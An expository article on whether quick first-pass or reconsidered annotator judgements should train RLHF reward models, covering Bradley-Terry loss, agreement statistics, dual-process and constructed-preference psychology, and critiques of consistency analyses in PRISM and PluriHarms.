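# Quick and considered annotator judgements of AI outputs, and which should train reward models

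## What quick and considered labels are, and how a reward model uses them

Developers of chatbots and image generators tune their models on human judgements. People called annotators compare two or more outputs for the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to score any output, and the developer then trains the chatbot or image generator to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators usually see each comparison once and answer quickly. They sometimes answer differently when they look again, and researchers disagree about which answer a reward model should learn from.

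Quick votes can favour a wrong answer, as one did on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. One answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, while the other gave the difference in volume correctly. The visitor voted for the first. The round pan has a base of π × 4.5² ≈ 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 9 × 13 = 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much. Surge AI, which published the example, thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident. The company also says that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. It sells human labelling, so it has an interest in making casual votes look bad, and its explanation of the visitor's choice is a guess.

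The visitor's vote is a first-pass label, the judgement someone gives on first reading with no prompt to reconsider. If the same visitor then works out the two areas and votes again, the second vote is a considered label, because something came between the two votes. If the second vote goes to the correct answer, it is also a revised label, meaning a considered label that differs from the same person's earlier one. A correction by somebody else does not count as a revision here. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), for instance, "first-pass" annotators mark errors in chatbots' medical answers before the work goes to adjudicators. When an adjudicator overrules a first-pass annotator, we don't learn whether that annotator would have changed their mind.

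The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers, as in the cake pan example, among the common errors in preference data, and gives fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. In an experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants made five choices each between a falsehood and a true but uninformative answer, and they chose the falsehood in 273 of the 400 cases (68%). They then had to verify particular sentences from the answer they preferred, and did so correctly in 232 of those 273 cases. So most of them could judge whether a sentence was true when asked to, but the preference question had not asked them. They still might not have changed their choices, since a person can know that an answer is false and prefer it to an uninformative one.

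### Six meanings of "considered"

Researchers have put quite different things between a first answer and a second, and the word "considered" covers all of them.

| Addition | The cake-pan voter | What might change the label |
|---|---|---|
| More time | gets two minutes instead of ten seconds | They notice a detail they had skimmed over |
| More information | gets a calculator, a search engine or an expert's note | An error comes to light that rereading alone would not reveal |
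| A demand for reasons | must write down why one answer is better | They look for a ground they can defend, perhaps a different one from the ground they chose on |
| Discussion | talks to someone who voted the other way | They hear a good argument, or give way to a more forceful person |
| A second occasion | meets the same pair again three days later | Their mood, attention or memory differs, though the pair does not |
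| Knowledge of consequences | follows the advice and watches the batter run over | They judge the answer by its results |

A changed label means something different in each row. If the voter switches after looking up the areas, there is good reason to think the first vote was a mistake. If they switch three days later without new information, chance probably affected at least one vote, and there is no more reason to trust the later vote than the earlier one.

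Labelling projects often combine several additions. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to justify every choice in one or two sentences and encouraged them to search the internet, but barred help from language models. The annotators did not first label the same pairs unaided, so it is impossible to tell from the data how many choices the searching or writing changed.

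### From labels to scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the standard construction. They took a language model, removed its last layer (the one that produces words) and trained what remained to read a prompt with a response and put out a single number, r. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

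P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

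Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the correct cake-pan answer a score of 1.5 and the wrong one 0.5. With a gap of 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to a vote for the correct answer and 0.27 to a vote for the wrong one. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 for a label favouring the correct answer and −log 0.27 = 1.31 for the visitor's actual vote, which favoured the wrong one. The strength with which a label pushes the gap up or down equals one minus the probability the model gave to that choice. The visitor's first-pass label therefore pushes towards the wrong answer with a strength of 0.73, while the revised label would have pushed towards the correct one with a strength of 0.27. One bad label has little effect among tens of thousands, but a bias towards confident prose that many annotators share would not average out.

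Under this formula, additional labels on the same pair can give its loss a minimum at a finite gap. If three out of four annotators choose A, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10, where the predicted probability of A is 75%. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the labels on other, similar pairs limit the gap.

The loss does not record how the annotator arrived at a choice, so a vote made after two seconds enters it in the same form as one made after ten minutes of searching. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked their crowdworkers at Anthropic how strongly they preferred the winning response, but they used the answers only to drop the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors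 rank four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so one hasty reading of one response can affect up to eight of them.

Most pipelines collect one label per pair and no second judgement. Ouyang and colleagues said that cost was why a single contractor labelled most of their comparisons, and the practice seems to have lasted. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four labels on every pair, but the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one, drawn at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) likewise treats the single annotation per pair as an implicit assumption of the method. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, required three to five annotators per pair, and the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. However, extra annotators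 only add more first answers, so a pair can have five labels and still have no revised ones.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated judgements of the same item give the same answer. Self-consistency is the rate at which one annotator's answers match when they judge an item again, and inter-annotator agreement is the rate at which different annotators' answers match. Validity is whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure.

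An annotator who always votes for the more confident answer will pick the wrong cake-pan answer every time, and a group of such annotators would agree perfectly. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler case: an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look highly reliable while measuring something other than what the developer had in mind. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. Their reward model scored a polished answer about US presidential elections, which put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538), much higher than a plain admission of ignorance. The researchers wrote the polished answer themselves, and it was unlike the model-written text in the training data, so the labels may not have caused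 that error.

A label that is close to random cannot be a valid measure of anything. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. People may answer inconsistently like this because they have no opinion on the question (non-attitudes) or because they form one while answering (constructed preferences).

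The right judgement is harder to define when no fact settles the matter. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) categorised the causes of annotator disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors and faulty outputs played a part in only 14% and 24%. These figures may understate how much checking facts would help, because the sample leaves out pairs where annotators agreed because a fluent error had fooled them all.

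### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It ignores the matches that luck would produce. Let two annotators check 100 chatbot answers for factual errors, and let each of them pass 90. They agree on 84: both pass 82 and both fail 2. That sounds good, but two people who each passed 90% of the answers at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

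kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If both annotators had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Verdicts were lopsided in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), where language models acting as judges agreed on 84.3% of their verdicts about whether sources supported an answer. Chance-corrected agreement was comparatively low because 86% of the answers received the same verdict.

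Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.16 and the expected disagreement, calculated from the pooled 200 labels, is 0.181, so alpha is about 0.12. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which arguments were more persuasive, and their pairwise agreement was 56.0%, which corresponded to an alpha of 0.118.

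The number of options also affects what an agreement rate means. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which researchers agreed about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four responses. Chance alone would give 25%, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.47. With only two responses, the same 60% would give 0.20.

Many published agreement figures come from data that has already been filtered to remove disagreement. The kappa for helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers dropped annotators they did not trust and kept only the three labels per item that agreed best. Wang and colleagues used a similar filter, also removed pairs on which even the best three labels differed widely, and reported 0.890, which they attribute partly to the filter. (These kappas are weighted, so large differences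 on the rating scale count for much more than small ones.) Zhang and colleagues restored all the labels and found 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref. Those two values are a better guide to how far annotators' first answers agree. Nobody reconsiders their answer in this kind of filtering, and it can discard the label of the only annotator who checked a response's arithmetic.

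For Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless dataset, Bai and colleagues reported an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, on about 320 comparisons, and called it poor. If both groups picked each side equally often, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. In the same year, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among their own contractors, whom they had screened and trained.

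Later relabelling of Anthropic's data has not found much higher agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 of its pairs, two students to a pair, with "none" as a third option. The students agreed on 59%. Given how often they chose each option, chance agreement would be about 36%, so this is a somewhat better result than 63% on two options. The published weighted kappa is 0.40. Wu's 50 online participants matched the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement has been higher on other material. On 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), with ties allowed, human agreement was close to 80%.

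People can disagree with each other even when each person's own view is stable. Dsouza and Kovatchev could also check whether each student's judgements were consistent, because the students rated the same responses one at a time on a separate occasion. The choices implied by those ratings matched the student's own direct choices in 60% of cases, about as often as two different students matched each other.

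## What psychology predicts about second thoughts

Psychologists have at least four explanations for why someone might judge the same thing differently the second time, and these explanations lead to different advice about which judgement to keep.

| Explanation | Expected result of reconsidering | Answer to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation corrects errors | The second answer is right more often | The second |
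| People construct preferences as they answer | The second answer may differ but is no better | Neither has priority |
| Analysing one's reasons distorts judgement | The second answer is worse if the person had to explain it | The first |
| Every answer contains random error | The two answers err by different amounts, sometimes in opposite directions | Both, averaged |

Different explanations can apply to the same annotator, who might correct an arithmetic mistake in one comparison and waver over a matter of taste in the next.

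### Correcting a first impression

Dual-process theory divides thinking into intuition, which is fast and takes little effort, and deliberation, which is slower and takes more. Many psychologists call these System 1 and System 2. In the traditional version of the theory, people get an answer from intuition and correct it only if they go on to deliberate. In a standard example, people choose one of two trays and win a prize if they draw a red marble from it. The small tray has 1 red marble out of 10, and the large tray has 9 out of 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. According to the traditional version, they would have to stop and compare the proportions to choose correctly.

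In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested the theory on news headlines. They used the two-response method, in which people answer a question under conditions that make deliberation difficult and then answer it again without constraints. Participants recruited online saw 16 headlines from social media, half of them false, and said whether each described something that had really happened. For the first answer, they had seven seconds, the average reading time in an earlier test, and had to keep a pattern of five dots in memory. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. A separate group answered only once, with no deadline and nothing to memorise. The experiment had 1,012 participants, and the researchers had planned for 600 in the two-answer group and 400 in the other.

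When participants reconsidered, they believed fewer of the false headlines, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed. The ratio of the odds of accepting a true headline to the odds of accepting a false one grew by a factor of about 1.4 (regression coefficient 0.36, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.52). For example, a ratio of five would have risen to about seven.

Bago and colleagues found no sign that more thought made participants readier to believe headlines that suited their party and less ready to believe the others (coefficient 0.004, interval −0.16 to 0.17). A competing theory, that people deliberate to defend their political identity, predicts such an effect. Participants did favour headlines that suited their party, but equally in their first and second answers.

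Seven seconds and a memory task are harsher conditions than most annotators work under, so the group that answered once is a better model of an ordinary first-pass label. That group told true headlines from false ones better than the other participants did in their rushed answers, and at least as well as they did in their final answers. It did better than those final answers on headlines that went against the reader's politics and on the neutral headlines in a pre-test with 623 people. The other participants' final answers seem to have stayed too close to their rushed ones, an effect called anchoring. The experiment therefore supports letting people think before they answer more than it supports collecting a quick answer and then asking for another.

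### Whether fast and slow thinking give different answers

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the evidence is against exclusivity, the assumption that intuition produces only the tempting answers and deliberation only the sound ones. If that assumption held, a label would be suspect just because it was quick. He cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which restricting deliberation on a range of classic reasoning problems lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. Deliberation helped, but people still gave most of the correct answers when it was restricted.

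The two-response method gives more direct evidence. Consider a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. In the experiments that De Neys reviews, people who ended with the right answer had usually given it when rushed too, whereas exclusivity predicts that they would first say 10 cents and then correct themselves. He reports the same pattern for moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and for decisions about sharing money. Even people who give the tempting wrong answer tend to be slower and less confident on such problems than on similar ones without a trap, which suggests that they partly register the alternative. A few studies have not found this difference.

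De Neys also asks how people know when to start deliberating. If they did so whenever their intuitive answer conflicted with the deliberate one, they would need to deliberate before they could notice the conflict.

Dual-process theorists have tried several ways out of this circle. Some propose that people check their intuitions with a little low-effort deliberation. De Neys answers that if this is enough to produce the alternative answer, the theory no longer needs demanding deliberation, and if it isn't, people still have nothing to compare the intuition with. Others add a third system to compare the answers, but it too would need the deliberate answer first. Another proposal has intuition and deliberation always running side by side. This removes the need for a switch, but people would then spend effort on problems that need none and have to wait for the slow answer before trusting the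 fast one. The puzzle is easier to solve if intuition can supply both answers, because a person could then notice the conflict without deliberating.

Defenders of exclusivity also reply that participants may deliberate a little even when rushed. De Neys points out that the experiments once cited in favour of exclusivity relied on the same restrictions, and that tightening them typically leaves the results unchanged. However, he concedes that no experiment can rule exclusivity out, since the theory sets no threshold of time or effort at which intuition ends. He also accepts that people sometimes correct an intuitive error by deliberating, though he considers this the exception.

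Slower thinking can improve answers without being a different kind of thinking. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose between two stocks 60 times, using recommendations from four experts whose past accuracy was shown. They told one group to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the other to take its time and reflect. In one task, an expert who is right 87% of the time favours stock A, two experts who are right 76% and 60% of the time favour stock B, and the fourth recommends both. The first expert's advice gives odds of 0.87/0.13 ≈ 6.7 for A, while the two who favour B together give odds of about 3.2 × 1.5 = 4.8 for B, so A is the better choice.

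The reflective group picked the statistically better stock more often, but the same model of the decision process best fitted most people in both groups. In this model, the options and the pieces of evidence strengthen or weaken one another until a favourite emerges. The researchers found no shift towards step-by-step rules in the reflective group. Consistent with this, Bago and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective reasoning were better at spotting false headlines even when rushed, and that their advantage grew when they had time to think. So a quick label from a capable annotator may well be right, though more time may still help.

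### Preferences made on the spot

Many of the comparisons that annotators make have no right answer, unlike the questions about headlines and marbles. According to Slovic (1995), whose work Ghafouri and colleagues summarise, people build a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant then, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold.

The main evidence is that answers change with the form of the question. In preference reversals, which Lichtenstein and Slovic described in 1971, people choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale. Something similar may explain why the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often gave ratings that did not match their own direct choices. People also decide differently about a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.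 The political scientist John Zaller extended the idea to public opinion in 1992, arguing that people hold a mixture of considerations on an issue and that their answer depends on which ones are in mind at the time.

An annotator comparing a long reply with a short one might choose the long one on Monday because it is thorough and the short one on Thursday because it is quicker to read. Both reasons are legitimate, so neither label is a mistake. Reconsidering would improve the label only if it brought in something the annotator cares about but had overlooked.

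Converse (1964) identified a more extreme case. He compared each person's answers to the same political questions on different occasions, and on several issues the correlation was low. Ghafouri and colleagues summarize these answers as "essentially random", which suggests that many respondents had no opinion to report. The usual explanation is that they answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, the distribution of answers changes greatly.

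It is hard to distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes using repeated answers alone. If an annotator chooses A with probability p on each occasion, two independent answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 68% agreement after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could therefore come from annotators who had an 80% chance of choosing a particular output in every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same rate would result if they had firm views on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Every label would carry some information about what the annotator likes in the first case, but almost two-thirds would carry none in the second.

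Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the difference matters for what a developer should do with the labels. An annotator who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from, whereas random answers contain no preference to learn. The 75% could also come from surface wording or the order of the responses on the screen, which would make the label consistent for a bad reason. They suggest looking for answers that stay the same over time and under rewording, fit the person's related attitudes and predict their behaviour.

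These ideas come mostly from research on political opinions and on choices between gambles or treatments. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is often easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions about political neutrality, harm or emotional support.

### When giving reasons makes judgements worse

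Asking annotators for reasons to get more careful labels could backfire, judging by *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). The paper compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than those who had not. In the paper's other study, 243 students stated preferences for college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both exercises moved students away from expert opinion.

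Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) discuss how this could happen. When people look for reasons, they may happen to think of one that conflicts with their existing attitude, and they change the attitude to fit. A student judging jam, for example, might find lumps easier to write about than flavour, and end up preferring the smoothest jar. This explanation fits Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgements. It also fits experiments on choice blindness, in which people explain choices they did not make.

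Whether the changed preferences were worse depends on the standard used to judge them. A student who likes a jam that the experts dislike has made no error about her own taste. Wilson and colleagues concede that an attitude someone has thought about could be better informed and less impulsive. Their case for harm rests on the assumption that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. That is plausible for jam, which the students had eaten all their lives, but less so for a contract clause or a medical answer.

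The result is most worrying for a developer who wants annotators to agree with experts on matters that are hard to put into words, such as style. The risk is smaller for factual comparisons, because an annotator can check a reason like "the pans have different areas" and drop it if it is wrong. The jam study was also small, although the study of courses had about five times as many participants.

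### Averaging two guesses

If each answer is a judgement that tracks the truth plus some random error, then asking again gives another sample, and averaging the two partly cancels the errors. Vul and Pashler (2008) tested this with eight general-knowledge questions whose answers are percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. After answering all eight, participants were unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. One group guessed again immediately and another three weeks later.

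Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with psychology students in Belgium after registering their plan. The table gives the mean squared error in both studies (lower is better).

| Study and delay | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, no delay | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
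| Steegen and colleagues, no delay | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups, the average was more accurate than either guess, and the second guess was less accurate than the first. The second guess may have been worse partly because participants had to change their answer, which forced some of them to abandon their best guess.

Averaging the two guesses gave a modest gain. Without a delay, it reduced the squared error of the first guess by about 8% in both studies. With a delay, the reduction was 18% in the original and 10% in the replication. It is uncertain whether waiting helps, because the delay significantly increased the gain over the first guess only in the original study and the gain over the second guess only in the replication. Two earlier attempts to reproduce the effect without a delay found it, and two others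 had results in the same direction that were not conclusive.

Averaging removes only the part of a person's error that varies from one occasion to the next. Write σ² for the variance of that random error and τ² for the variance of each person's own constant bias, and leave out any bias that everyone shares:

expected squared error of n guesses by one person = τ² + σ²/n

expected squared error of one guess each by n people = (τ² + σ²)/n

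van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, estimated these quantities from about 1.2 million entries in competitions at Dutch casinos. Visitors guessed how many objects were in a giant champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Once the researchers had allowed for learning, τ² was about twice σ². With τ² = 2 and σ² = 1, a single guess has an expected error of 3. Two guesses by one person bring it down to 2.5, and unlimited guesses bring it down only to 2, while two people guessing once each get 1.5. The actual averages showed the same: many guesses from one person were barely better than one guess each from two people.

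In the casino data, unlike the laboratory results, players' second guesses were better than their first in all three years, perhaps because they could talk to other people and think about the problem between visits. Delay also seemed to help more than it did in the laboratory. Averaging a player's two guesses cut the error of the individual guesses by 16–18% when the player entered both at once and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. Players chose their own timing, though, so those who waited may have differed from those who did not.

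Asking people how their first guess was wrong can reduce the benefit of averaging it with a second guess. Averaging helps only if the second guess moves towards the true value and does not overshoot it by too much. If the true value is 50 and the first guess is 45, the second must fall between 45 and 65. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine experiments with 8,465 participants, some of whom had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. The question made people more likely to give a more extreme second guess, so someone whose first guess was high was more likely to go higher still. It reduced the gain from averaging, and sometimes reversed it, when the correct answer was not extreme, but increased the gain when it was.

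Other prompts can also help on some questions and harm on others. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* describes asking people to make their second guess from the perspective of someone they disagree with. The researchers recommend this method in general, but it made averages less accurate when people estimated the share of American adults who own a cell phone. The correct answer was 95%, and participants who took the opposing view often made extreme guesses that pulled the average away from that figure.

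Pairwise preferences gain less from a second sample than numerical guesses do, because there is no midpoint between response A and response B. Suppose an annotator picks the better response 70% of the time, with independent errors. Two votes both pick the better response 49% of the time and split 42% of the time. If a coin flip decides the splits, the result is right 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, the same as with one vote. A third vote would raise this to 78%, though the gain would be smaller if the annotator repeated the same misreading. The second vote still helps identify pairs the annotator is unsure about.

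### Facts, tastes and contested values

For factual questions, the evidence favours error correction if annotators can find the error by thinking or checking. Participants in the headline experiment could often do this, since many false headlines are implausible on reflection. The random-error account fits better when people guess what share of the world's airports are in the United States, because they have little more to go on the second time.

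Constructed preference best fits judgements of taste. If an annotator prefers a plain style today and an ornate one next week, the proportion of times they choose each describes them better than either label alone. Wilson and Schooler's results also give a reason not to require annotators to explain such choices, although that reason is weaker if the aim is to learn what the annotators themselves enjoy.

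On contested values, the effect of a second thought probably depends on how settled the annotator's views are. People who have never considered a question may give non-attitudes, as many of Converse's respondents seem to have done, and their second answers would be no more informative than their first. People with settled convictions should mostly give the same answer again, as participants usually did in the moral dilemma studies that De Neys reviews. People between these extremes probably construct their preferences when asked, and whether they change their answer may depend on which value they had in mind. The headline experiment is of little help here, even though it was about politics, because participants judged whether events had happened, not whether they were good.

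## Repeated ratings by the same annotator

Researchers rarely check whether an annotator would give the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such a check. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small experiments or from incidental repeats in data collected for another purpose.

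### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants chatted with language models and scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" (1) to "Perfect" (100), without seeing the number. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

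To find similar prompts, the researchers used a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts that have similar meanings. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

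The PRISM figure does not measure how often people changed their minds about the same response, because PRISM matched the prompts, not the responses that participants scored. According to the paper's appendix, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those had both responses from the same model. The other 71 pairs had different responses, which may have deserved different scores.

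The published PRISM numbers are also hard to reconcile. A second table in the appendix has 43,933 pairs at the same 0.9 cut-off, 55% of them inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs and that ratings differed by 23.7 points on average. Both figures seem to come from this larger set. An average difference of 23.7 points across the 683 pairs would require the 136 inconsistent ones to differ by at least 59 points on average, but the 44 exact repeats among them differed by 35. The researchers do not explain the two counts. The larger set probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which people would naturally score differently.

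The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. One participant scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. A non-committal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54, and a response that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by their likely cause. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as not reading the response, and 1 as a genuine view that had not yet settled. They selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate that rate, and they do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. One greeting with three scores also counts as three inconsistent pairs.

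The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and decided that nobody could have one about a greeting. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were then classified as non-attitudes.

Some participants may have had good reasons for their different scores, because PRISM shows responses side by side. A plain greeting might deserve 100 next to a garbled one and 50 next to a friendlier one. Participants first compared several models, then continued with the one they preferred, which gave two responses at each turn. Across PRISM, average scores rose and their range narrowed after the first turn. This does not prove that neighbouring responses affected the scores, since participants had by then moved on to a model they liked.

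Some of the "repeats" may have been on screen together. In one case, a user thanked the model for its advice, and the model's reply about investing money received scores of 100 and 50. The model more likely generated the same text twice in one turn, since a user is unlikely to have typed the same thanks in two conversations and received the same reply word for word. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which is odd on a slider with hidden numbers. If the slider started in the middle, a participant could have scored one copy and left the other untouched. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions and do not consider this possibility.

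### Rewording the same request

The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. For example, the researcher judged a request to describe children tormenting a stray cat less harmful than a request for a story of abuse over several days, with injuries.

Including the four unequal pairs inflates the 36% rate. The published percentages imply that annotators rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 comparisons. The researchers expected this and counted it as consistent in their detailed analysis, but as inconsistent in the headline figure. Counting those comparisons as consistent reduces the number of inconsistent ones from 240 to 134, or 20% of the total. In 31 comparisons, annotators rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One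 annotator gave the milder cat prompt 100 and the more graphic one 6.

On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of comparisons differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

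Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that annotators responded to the wording rather than the underlying request. The reactor pair supports this, since chance alone would be unlikely to move the average rating by 15 points. One annotator rated the first version 100 and the second 0. But the second version mentions maximising power output, which some annotators may have considered a legitimate aim, so the two requests may not have been equivalent.

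The app pair is harder to interpret. Its averages were almost equal, so individual annotators' ratings moved in both directions, as they would if people were answering erratically. Separating the effect of wording from ordinary variation requires knowing how much the same people's ratings change when the wording stays the same, and PluriHarms has no such repeats. The follow-up survey, with 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts, could not settle the question either.

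### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases a dataset's harm ratings downwards. For this they used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and took each annotator's ratings on every theme where that person had rated at least five prompts:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

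A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than those with ratios above it. The correlation between annotators' ratios and their average harm ratings was −0.65.

The researchers then simulated small labelling projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. They report that removing the high-inconsistency annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. They removed everyone with above-median inconsistency, though in the discussion they describe this as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators".

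In the appendix, the labels for 17 prompts flipped when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of annotators instead of all of them, and 11 flipped when they kept only the less consistent half. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, but the paper does not give the total. The researchers did not try keeping a random half, so we do not know how many labels would have flipped just from halving the number of annotators.

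A bigger problem is that the ratio compares ratings of different prompts on one theme, rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe cases therefore gets a higher ratio than one who rates them all the same.

The limits of the scale could also produce part of the link with harshness. Someone whose ratings average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 can have a standard deviation of up to 50, but someone who averages 90 cannot exceed 30. The researchers divide by each annotator's own variance to allow for differences in how people use the scale. This works for someone who rates every prompt near 90, but not for someone who rates harmless prompts near 0 and all the harmful ones near 100.

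Two hypothetical annotators both give 5 to harmless prompts, which make up half of the dataset. The strict annotator's ratings on each harmful theme are 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100. The other annotator's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90.

| | Strict annotator | Other annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 50.5 | 37.5 |
| Variance within a harmful theme | 17.5 | 250 |
| Variance of all ratings | 2,077 | 1,156 |
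| Inconsistency ratio | about 0.01 | about 0.22 |

The second annotator looks more than 20 times as inconsistent, and more lenient, even if both would repeat their own ratings exactly tomorrow. Removing such people would exclude some of the annotators who best distinguish degrees of harm. We don't know how much this explains the real correlation, and having the same people rate the same prompts again would be a much better test.

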